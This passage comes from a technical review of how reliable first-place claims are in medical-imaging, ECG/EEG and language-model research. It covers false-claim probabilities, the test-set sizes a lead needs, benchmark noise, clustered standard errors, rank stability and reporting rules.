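Under this method, the probability that a claimed lead is false can never exceed 50%, so in every one of these papers the winner is more likely than not to be the better method. The published shares also limit how many leads are false. If every paper were at the bottom of its band (30% for the "above 30%" group, 5% for those between 5% and 30%, and zero for the rest), about 19% of the classification winners would not be better than their runners-up. If every paper were at the top of its band, the figure would be 38%. For segmentation, the limits are 9% and 23%. Most of the claimed winners are therefore probably better than their runners-up, but readers can't tell from the results tables which ones aren't.

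A 5% threshold is lenient. With a flat prior, the probability of a false claim nearly equals a one-sided p-value, so the usual two-sided test at 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of 2.5% here, which more papers would fail.

### The borrowed congruence

The papers don't report congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues took it from other data. For classification, they ran five network architectures on 12 medical-imaging tasks and found a median congruence of 0.67. For segmentation, the median correlation among the 19 competition entries was also 0.67. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of images and the second is a correlation.

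As a sensitivity analysis, the group repeated the calculation with the lower and upper quartiles of congruence (0.47 and 0.83 for classification, 0.44 and 0.82 for segmentation) and also varied the estimated standard deviations. They report that their conclusions hold throughout.

This is fairly reassuring for segmentation. In the example with 62 images, the probability is 31% at a correlation of 0.44 and 19% at 0.82.

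The classification check is weaker than it looks, because congruence, the share of images that both methods get right, depends heavily on their accuracy. Two methods with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 must both be right on at least 79% of images, so a congruence of 0.67 is impossible. In such cases the researchers substituted the nearest possible value, here 0.79, which assumes that the two methods never get the same image wrong. Real classifiers tend to fail together on blurred or ambiguous images, so this assumption exaggerates their disagreement and hence the noise.

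With 500 test images and these two accuracies, the assumption changes the result as follows:

| Images both methods get wrong | Images only one gets right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the substituted value) | 21% | 31% |
| 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 8% | 5% | 16% |

The substitution applies whenever the two accuracies average more than 83.5%. Above 91.5%, even the upper quartile of 0.83 is impossibly low, so all three versions of the sensitivity analysis use the same substituted number and give the same result. For methods with accuracies below 67%, the error is in the opposite direction, because the nearest possible value then implies that B is never right where A is wrong.

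The 86% figure probably holds despite this problem. With 500 images and a lead of five images, the probability falls below 5% only if the methods disagree on seven images or fewer, which would be unusual for two different networks. The 58% figure is much less reliable, because in the table above, a realistic number of images that both methods get wrong can lower a paper's probability from above 30% to well below it.

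It may also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of paper. Christodoulou and colleagues attribute the worse result for classification to the smaller amount of information each image provides. A classification is only right or wrong, while a Dice score summarises thousands of pixels. In the two worked examples, one segmentation image is worth about seven classification images. But the median classification test set is eight times as large, and the two examples give nearly the same results, 24% and 26%.

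### Priors, rivals and repeated patients

Under the flat prior, a true gap of 0.30 between the top two methods is as plausible as a gap of 0.01, but anyone who knows the field would expect small gaps. A sceptical prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, raises the 24% in the example to 34%. If there is good reason to expect an improvement of about 0.01, a prior centred there with the same standard deviation lowers the 24% to 11%. With 4,000 images, the sceptical prior only raises the probability from 2% to 4%, so the choice of prior matters little when the test set is large.

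The 50% ceiling is a consequence of the prior, although *How does it work?*, a guide to the group's method from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), presents it as a matter of definition. Someone with strong earlier evidence for the runner-up could reasonably put the probability above 50%.

The survey compares only the top two methods in each paper, but a method is the best only if it beats every rival. If three rivals each had a 24% chance of being at least as good as the winner, the chance that at least one of them was could be anywhere from 24% to 72%, depending on how their errors overlap. The survey's probabilities therefore understate the chance that a claim to be the best is false.

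They are also too low where several test images come from the same patient, because the formulas treat every image as independent. Reinke and colleagues measured this effect in surgical-video models by computing intervals twice, first resampling single frames and then resampling whole videos and the frames within them. For outlining instruments, with 2,231 frames from ten videos, the second method made the intervals for Dice 2.3 times as wide. For recognising surgical actions, with 3,946 frames from 45 videos, it made the intervals for mean average precision 13.3 times as wide.

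The formulas also leave out training noise and the advantage a team gains by tuning its own method harder or by trying several versions on the test set. Christodoulou and colleagues discuss such overfitting as a cause of false claims, but their estimates don't account for it. All of these omissions make the published probabilities too low, while the substituted congruence makes many of those for classification too high. The congruence problem doesn't arise in this form for segmentation, so the 53% figure there looks more like an underestimate.

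### What reviewers objected to

MICCAI publishes its reviews, and several objections to Christodoulou and colleagues' 2024 survey apply to the later one as well.

One reviewer recommended a weak rejection, mainly because the curve used to estimate missing standard deviations had not been validated enough. The researchers had tested it on 56 past competitions. For test sets of more than 20 cases, they found a median difference of 0.0024 between the predicted and actual widths of the intervals. That would be very good, but the quartiles they print for the same difference, 0.0097 and 0.0422, are both above the median, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The reviewer also considered training noise at least as relevant as test-sampling noise.

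Another reviewer asked for a comparison with human experts. If two radiologists' outlines of the same tumour differ by far more than 0.01, a lead of 0.01 may have no practical value, even if a larger test set confirmed it. The researchers called the suggestion excellent and promised to include the comparison if space allowed.

Two reviewers questioned the focus on a single conference, and one also objected to covering only one year. The researchers replied that each paper takes hours to screen and that MICCAI is representative of high-quality work. Both surveys use MICCAI 2023 papers, so they can't show whether journals, which allow more space for statistics, do better.

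### How many test images a lead needs

Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives a rule for classification:

n ≈ k × d / g²

Here g is the lead, d is the share of images on which exactly one method is right, and k depends on the purpose. For judging a lead that a paper has already reported, k = 2.7 lowers the probability of a false claim to 5%. Planning a study requires a larger k, because if the true lead is exactly g, about half of all test sets will show a smaller one, and a test set that just meets the first standard will often be too small to detect it. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at 0.05, k is about 7.8.

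| Lead | Disagreement | Images to support a reported lead | Images to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 680 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 1,400 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 5,400 | 16,000 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 11,000 | 31,000 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of test images needed, which is also proportional to the disagreement, d. A team can estimate d from its validation data before it collects a test set. These numbers assume independent images, so a test set with several images per patient needs to be larger.

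For segmentation, the variance of the per-image difference in Dice replaces d. In the example with mean scores near 0.80, that variance is about 0.015, so a reported lead of 0.01 needs about 400 test images to support it, and a study planned to detect a lead of that size needs about 1,200.

Christodoulou and colleagues ran simulations for the same purpose and concluded that supporting a lead of 0.01 in accuracy takes at least eight times the median test set of 500 images, and a lead of 0.01 in Dice ten times the median of 62. Their figures and the rule agree on the order of magnitude, and closer agreement can't be expected because the answer depends so strongly on d. Reliable confidence intervals also require a minimum test-set size, which André and colleagues put at between a few dozen and several thousand cases.

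Few hospitals can label 8,000 extra images for one comparison. Testing on several smaller datasets can sometimes substitute, because winning on nearly all of them is better evidence than any single lead. *Camyla* (2026), which presents an automated research system for segmentation, counts a dataset as a win if the system beats a tuned baseline by more than half a percentage point. One of the system's two runs won more often than a 50% chance per dataset would predict (p = 0.015). Counting a win in either run gives p = 0.002, but 50% is then the wrong comparison, because two independent runs that each had a 50% chance would produce at least one win 75% of the time.

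A higher average across datasets does not guarantee a consistent lead. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) examined ten public leaderboards from several fields of AI. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the higher average had at least one of three weaknesses: its lead was tiny relative to the variation between tasks, it won on no more than 60% of the tasks, or removing a fifth or fewer of the tasks could reverse the order.

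Researchers who have their own predictions don't need to use a congruence estimate from other work. They can upload a score for every test case to DKFZ's *Claims Reloaded*, a free online tool based on the 2025 survey. Reviewers of a paper can enter its published figures instead. The page that runs the calculation, *False claims estimator*, supports only accuracy and Dice. Pre-training papers usually report AUROC or macro-AUROC, and for a lead in either metric, a paired bootstrap over patients serves the same purpose.

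## Language models: when rankings of pre-training data hold and when they do not

For language models, a new pre-training method is often a new choice of text. A team filters web pages more strictly or mixes in more code, trains a model on the result, and reports higher scores on question-answering benchmarks. Training a large model on every candidate corpus would cost too much, so teams usually train small models, rank the corpora by their scores, and use the winner for the large run. The winner's lead among the small models may be noise, and even a real lead may not hold for larger models.

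### Choosing a corpus from small runs

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) checked how often such choices are right by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The largest models each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The project took about 820,000 hours of processor time, so few other groups could repeat it.

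The score is the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. In each pair, the correct choice is the corpus with the higher score at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' scores give the same order. Guessing would give 50%.

Rankings based on models with 150 million parameters are right for about 80% of the pairs, and training one such model takes only about 2% of the computation for a 1-billion-parameter model. None of the eight versions of a scaling law tested, each a formula fitted to several small sizes and extended to the large one, gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

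The 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. For a rough idea of how they differ, suppose that the corpora's scores at the two sizes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

share of pairs in the same order = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

and a share of 80% implies r = 0.81. The chance that a lead among the small models has the right direction then depends on its size, measured here in standard deviations of the scores across corpora:

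| Lead in the small run | Chance that the order holds at the large size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% |

Among 25 normally distributed scores, first and second place differ by 0.44 standard deviations on average, so the corpus that ranks first in small runs would beat the runner-up at the large size only about two times in three. Small runs are therefore much better for ruling out poor corpora than for finding the best one.

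The reference ranking is noisy too. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters is as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. At that level, the difference between two three-seed averages on one task has a standard error of 1.6 points. Some apparent errors in the small models' rankings may therefore be errors in the reference ranking.

Results also vary greatly between benchmarks. ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, gives fairly reliable decisions with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, decisions are better than guessing only when they are based on partly trained copies of the largest models.

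### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which benchmarks give reliable decisions. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / average score

The signal is measured across a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the noise is measured within a single training run. The noise appears in the scores of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, which move up and down even near the end. On ARC Challenge, the harder version of ARC Easy, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model span 1.7 percentage points, so a team that reports only the final checkpoint could have reported a noticeably different score by stopping slightly earlier.

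Dividing the signal by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and models of about 1.5 billion parameters, it is

0.587 / 0.153 = 3.8

Suppose both averages are 20% correct answers. The best and worst models are then 11.7 points apart, and a single run's score varies from checkpoint to checkpoint with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The comparison group has at least eight models. If it has exactly eight, neighbours in the ranking are 1.7 points apart on average, while the difference between two runs' final checkpoints has a standard deviation of 4.4 points (√2 × 3.1). Two models that are truly 1.7 points apart would come out in the right order only about 65% of the time.

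On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, the ratio at this size is 40. By the same calculation, the average gap between neighbours is four times the noise. At 32 billion parameters, the models' scores are closer together, so the ratio falls to 8 and the average gap is smaller than the noise. A benchmark that separates small models well may therefore not rank large ones reliably.

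A single training run can provide many checkpoints, whereas comparing seeds requires repeating the run. To test whether variation between checkpoints indicates variation between seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). This supports using checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, but the spread between checkpoints can't replace the spread between seeds in a confidence interval, because the correlation doesn't show that the two are equally large.

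Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio has a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicts it poorly. More questions don't necessarily help. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gives better decisions than all of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark more than ten times as large. The largest benchmark in the study, with about 33,000 machine-written questions, has the noisiest scores from checkpoint to checkpoint. Extra questions reduce test-sampling noise, but not the noise that comes from testing a single checkpoint of a single training run.

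### What averaging and a different metric gain

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy for the average of 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3% with a probability-based metric, and from 62% to 77% with the tasks' usual metrics, such as accuracy.

The researchers write that averaging across checkpoints improved decisions on all but two tasks. Their table supports this only if each task uses the best of three versions, which apply averaging to the small models, the large models or both. When it is applied to both, decision accuracy falls slightly on five of the tasks listed. Choosing the best version after seeing the results inflates the benefit, much as choosing an EEG encoder's best layer on the test set does. Averaging also does not remove the effect of the seed,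 because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

Changing the metric gains more. Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. Bits per byte instead measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower bits per byte is better. A small model that solves no programming problems can still give correct programs more probability than another model does, so bits per byte can rank models whose accuracies are all near zero. The table compares it with each task's usual metric. Decision accuracy here is for predicting the order of models at 1 billion parameters from models with 150 million.

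| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |

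With the usual metrics, choosing a corpus by its GSM8K or BoolQ score is no better than chance. Bits per byte is clearly better on most of these tasks. However, a high ratio does not guarantee accurate decisions. With bits per byte, BoolQ has the second-highest ratio in the table but the lowest decision accuracy. The signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one unusual corpus can make it large even if the others score about the same.

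The improvement in maths is also less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested something more practical, whether answer probabilities in small models predict accuracy in large ones. Using probabilities raised decision accuracy for programming from near chance to about 80%. For maths it stayed near chance, unless they ranked the large models by probability too, in which case it exceeded 80%. A team that wants its large model to solve more maths problems can't yet rely on either metric at this scale.

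A third remedy is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. If the researchers used the same models to choose the subjects and to test the choice, some of that gain comes from selection. They suggest that noisy subjects may also be badly made. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would put about seven there.

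Averages over many tasks can also be less reliable than some of the individual tasks. With bits per byte, the average of 30 tasks gives 84% decision accuracy, well below HellaSwag or MBPP alone. A few noisy components can make an average unreliable, as with macro-AUROC in the ECG benchmarks.

### Questions that share a passage

Heineman and colleagues measured noise from training. Confidence intervals for test-sampling noise must also account for related questions, just as they must for repeated recordings from one patient. A reading test, for example, may have 16 questions about one passage.

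In 2024 Miller recommended clustered standard errors for such benchmarks, a method that social scientists developed for grouped data:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s is the score on a question, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

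If a model answers two questions on each of two passages, and gets both right on the first passage and both wrong on the second, its average is 0.5. The ordinary standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4), or 0.25. The clustered standard error also counts the four ordered pairs of different questions from the same passage. The product of the two deviations from the average is 0.25 for each pair, so the sum divided by n² is 1/16, or 0.0625. The clustered standard error is √(0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.35, the same as for two independent questions, because the second question on each passage added no information.

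Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,040 |
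| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,850 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. Grouping barely changes the standard error on RACE-H, but on DROP it makes nearly nine tenths of the questions redundant. Miller concluded that the published intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow. For a paired comparison, the same formula applies to the differences between two models' scores.

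Repeated answers to one question form a group as well. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, K answers per question multiply the variance of the score by

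(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two answers per question removes a third of the variance and sampling four removes half, but no number can remove more than two thirds. Benchmarks that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, like those in *DataDecide*, don't have this noise.

*evalci* (2026) presents a software library that makes these calculations easier by computing paired and clustered comparisons from the scores on individual questions. The paper attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated answers, but that figure comes from the passages in DROP. The difference matters for planning because repeated answers can be averaged, while a reading test with too few passages needs more passages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers this kind of planning. The issue also affects programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from only 12 software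 projects.

### Small question sets

The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed over repeated test sets, which follows from the central limit theorem when there are many questions. Newer benchmarks often have few questions, because experts must write or check each one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a mathematics competition with 15 problems and MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning tasks.

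They tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers for each accuracy at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. The bootstrap's intervals also contained it too rarely, which fits André and colleagues' result for test sets of ten medical images.

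Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, from 1927. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval with the same kind of flat prior as in the medical-imaging survey. After k correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%. Three examples:

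| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The normal approximation gives a perfect score no uncertainty, and its interval for 19 correct answers out of 20 includes impossible accuracies above 1. These errors are largest near 0 and 1, and leading models often score near 1 on nearly solved benchmarks.

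The researchers' claim that the usual method dramatically underestimates uncertainty is fair for 20 questions but too strong for 100. An interval that behaves like a 92.5% interval needs to be only about 10% wider to reach 95%, whereas grouping tripled the standard error on DROP. For the large multiple-choice benchmarks that corpus comparisons mostly use, the normal approximation is adequate, and grouping is the more serious concern.

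The two problems can also occur together. In another simulation, Bowyer and colleagues let the model's accuracy vary from passage to passage. With small test sets, even the clustered formula gave intervals that missed the true value too often. The formula estimates the variation between passages from those in the test, and a handful is too few for a good estimate. The researchers favour Bayesian methods here because these can treat each passage's accuracy as another unknown.

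### Rankings that replicate when scores do not

There is also good evidence that rankings can be more stable than the scores they are based on. If a new test is harder for every model, all the scores fall but the order can stay the same.

Image recognition is the best-known case. For years, researchers compared models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many suspected that the field had adapted to that test. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy dropped, but the order of the models largely held. Later work found that ImageNet rankings also carried over to other image datasets, including one built to contrast with ImageNet.

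Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked for the same stability in rankings of language models. They ranked 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so on average two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order.

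Their explanation is that the language models were not equally prepared for the benchmarks. ImageNet models had usually trained on the same images, but each language-model developer chooses its own training text, some of which may resemble a benchmark's questions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

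The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of ranked pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes were for benchmarks that had seemed to be outliers. The average τ for NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer choices, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

These averages use plain ranks, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 20 points. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues treated two models as tied on a benchmark if their difference was not significant at the 95% level. Average agreement was then 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after it, so accounting for test-sampling noise changes little. Restricting the study to benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions also had little effect, giving averages of 0.51 and 0.80. Most of the disagreement before fine-tuning therefore arises because different benchmarks favour different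 models, and confidence intervals alone would not remove it.

Ranking models after fine-tuning compares how well they can perform with preparation. This suits a team that plans to adapt a model, but a user who wants a model to work immediately may need the original ranking. Fine-tuning also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by adapting models without a separate training set, using reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two maths benchmarks that had disagreed, much closer together. The same happened on held-out test questions, so the models had probably not just adapted to the questions used for the ranking.

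### Large gaps and close ones

Among those of the 61 models with published figures, pre-training computation varies by a factor of more than 5,000. Two benchmarks can easily both rank a model with 14 billion parameters above one with 70 million, but agreement was much lower when Zhang and colleagues compared more similar models. The table converts their τ values into the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order.

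| Models compared | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 76% | 88% |
| Pythia family, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 63% | 94% |
| Yi family, 6 to 9 billion | 63% | 65% |
| All models from 7 to 8 billion | 60% | 64% |
| All models from 9 to 10 billion | 58% | 72% |

The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, and the largest used about 170 times as much computation as the smallest. After fine-tuning, benchmarks rank almost all pairs of these models in the same order. The Yi base models differ by less than a factor of two in computation, and fine-tuning hardly improves agreement between benchmarks.

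This limits how far the study applies to claims for new pre-training methods, because those claims usually rest on comparisons between models of the same size. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a ranking on one benchmark predicts the order on another only 64% of the time, even after equal preparation. Noise could cause this, or the models could have different strengths. Telling which would require repeating the analysis with ties within each size group.

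Models of similar size can still differ clearly in score. The *DataDecide* models at each size differ only in their corpora and seeds, but the choice of corpus affects ARC Easy scores so much that small runs predict the order of 93% of pairs.

Agreement across benchmarks also does not rule out training noise, because each of the 61 models comes from one pre-training run. If a run was lucky in a way that helps on every task, all 24 benchmarks would rank that model too high. The CIFAR-10 experiments, in which a seed's advantage on one test set disappeared on another, suggest that this kind of luck is small, but those models were image classifiers. The direct test for two language-model corpora with close scores is to repeat the pre-training with new seeds, as Magnusson and colleagues did at 1 billion parameters.

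## What a paper should report before it claims first place

Many of the doubtful first-place claims in ECG, EEG and medical-imaging papers were noticed only because other researchers computed something the original papers could have reported. Conferences, journals and regulators already have rules about uncertainty, but the strictest apply to medical devices, and a research paper can satisfy the others without showing that its method beats the runner-up.

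### What existing rules require

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects any submission that lacks its checklist. For item 7, on statistical significance, authors should answer yes if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

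Authors may also answer no on the NeurIPS checklist. Under the instructions, this is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. A no is generally not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers only to "feel free to use" the checklist.

Answering yes to item 7 may not be enough to support a ranking. A team that trains five probes on one frozen encoder and reports their standard deviation satisfies the item, but those error bars leave out variation from the test cases and from pre-training. The item's earlier wording may have encouraged this. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) quotes the 2021 question, which gave repeated runs with different seeds as its example of error bars, and the longer 2023 question, which kept that example.

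The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language technology conference, is more specific about selection. It covers the number of training and evaluation runs, the criterion for choosing among settings, and the validation score corresponding to each test score. An EEG team that had chosen its best layer on the test set would have had to disclose that choice.

Two guidelines for scientific papers go further but only partly apply to pre-training research. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives 27 minimum reporting items for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It defines test data as data not used for training, tuning or model selection. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for research that uses machine learning to support a scientific claim, including the population the claim is about, the sample size and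 how often each outcome occurs. One of its eight modules covers metrics and uncertainty. *REFORMS* excludes research on machine-learning methods, "such as a typical NeurIPS paper", but notes that parts of the list could still be useful there. Both guidelines are voluntary unless a journal requires them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most direct wording. Its guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals" in a device's labelling, which includes its instructions and technical description. André and colleagues cite this guidance as a requirement, but it is marked as a draft with non-binding recommendations.

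Some types of medical device are subject to binding rules. A final order from FDA (2026), published in the federal regulations as eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, covers software that takes measurements from medical images and that the manufacturer may update under a plan agreed in advance. The software's labelling must give test results with confidence intervals, and the test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance and intervals for each. An older rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, has the same condition on test sets but doesn't mention intervals in its labelling requirements. Both rules are about how well one product works, so a manufacturer can comply without comparing it with a rival.

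### Whether checklists change what authors do

Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other fields. The record of the TRIPOD checklist is less encouraging. Nine years after its first version appeared in 2015, Collins and colleagues could still cite many reviews that found missing key details and overstated conclusions in prediction-model studies. These reviews don't show that the checklist failed, since reporting might have been even worse without it.

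There is little evidence about pre-training papers. NeurIPS (2021) introduced its checklist in the middle of the period that Berger and colleagues surveyed, yet the share of ECG papers that reported some measure of uncertainty was lower in 2023–2025 than in 2021–2022. Most of those papers may have appeared outside NeurIPS, so this is weak evidence against the checklist. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the ICLR conference, concludes that the statistical tools for evaluating language models exist but that researchers have adopted them unevenly.

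A question probably changes little by itself if authors can answer no and give a reason. Reviewers could more easily enforce a specific requirement, such as a table of paired differences, because they would see at once if it was missing.

### Four rules for benchmarks with many labels

Berger and colleagues propose four rules:

1. Treat the macro-average as a rough summary, and report the AUROC and AUPRC for each label.
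2. Give bootstrap confidence intervals.
3. Support any claim of improvement with a paired comparison.
4. Exclude labels with too few test examples.

They suggest reporting results for the most medically important labels in the main text and the full results in a supplement. They want the field to agree on those labels so that authors can't pick the ones that suit them.

The fourth rule lets authors choose how many positive test cases a label needs to be included, and that choice can decide the winner. When Berger and colleagues removed the four PTB-XL Form labels with fewer than ten positive test cases, first place passed from MERL to KED. A team that chose its cut-off after seeing both results could pick either winner, so authors should set the cut-off before testing. They should still list the excluded labels with their numbers of positives, since a rare diagnosis may matter a great deal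 to patients.

The rules also don't cover whether to resample patients or recordings, how many times to repeat the pre-training, or how to choose layers and settings.

### Which interval to use

André and colleagues turned their medical-imaging simulations into a decision tree for choosing an interval. They considered a method safe if its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 92% of the time in a typical case and at least 90% in nearly all cases. A recommended interval may therefore still be slightly too narrow. Their results support these choices:

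| Score | Suitable interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC or macro-AUROC | Percentile bootstrap | The most reliable across settings |
| Accuracy, up to about 25 cases | Wilson | Bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely |
| Mean Dice, about 10 cases | Student's t | Contains the true value 92.5% of the time, against 88–89% for the bootstraps |
| Median of any score | Percentile bootstrap | The BCa bootstrap fails badly |
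| Macro-averaged AUPRC | Basic bootstrap | The percentile and BCa versions improve very slowly as the test set grows |

The BCa bootstrap adjusts the percentile interval for bias and skew. It estimates the skew by recomputing the statistic with one case left out at a time, but for a median this produces at most three different values, too few for a good estimate. SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses BCa by default, so a researcher can get a poor interval for a median without any warning.

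The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed score. It is usually the worst of the three methods, but it succeeds with macro-averaged AUPRC, for reasons André and colleagues can't fully explain. Their simulations also assume independent cases and deal with one model at a time, so a ranking needs a further step.

### From a table of scores to rank intervals

Researchers can show how certain a ranking is by bootstrapping the whole table. In each resample of the patients, they record every method's rank and the difference in score between each pair of methods.

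The next table does this for three methods on PTB-XL Sub. The scores and intervals come from Berger and colleagues. The rank frequencies are calculated from those intervals using normal distributions. The study doesn't give the correlations between methods' scores across test sets, so they are assumed to be 0.4 for every pair.

| Method | Macro-AUROC | 95% interval | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
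| KED | 0.920 | 0.909 to 0.929 | 98% | 2% | Under 1% |
| MERL | 0.905 | 0.890 to 0.918 | 1% | 75% | 24% |
| D-BETA | 0.899 | 0.882 to 0.914 | Under 1% | 24% | 76% |

The middle 95% of a method's ranks may be a poor estimate of its rank interval, the range of positions compatible with the data. Using it here would put KED first with no uncertainty, and the other two methods would share second and third place.

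These frequencies are a useful description, but the resulting ranges are not valid confidence intervals. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, so a method that came first partly by luck keeps that advantage in every resample. The problem grows with the number of methods. On a leaderboard of 100 almost exactly equal methods, only one comes first in each resample, so the frequencies of first place add up to 100% and at most 40 methods can have a frequency of 2.5% or more. The other 60 or more get rank intervals that exclude first place. Because the methods are so close, the truly best one is about as likely as any other to be in that group, so its supposed 95% interval would miss its true rank at least 60% of the time.

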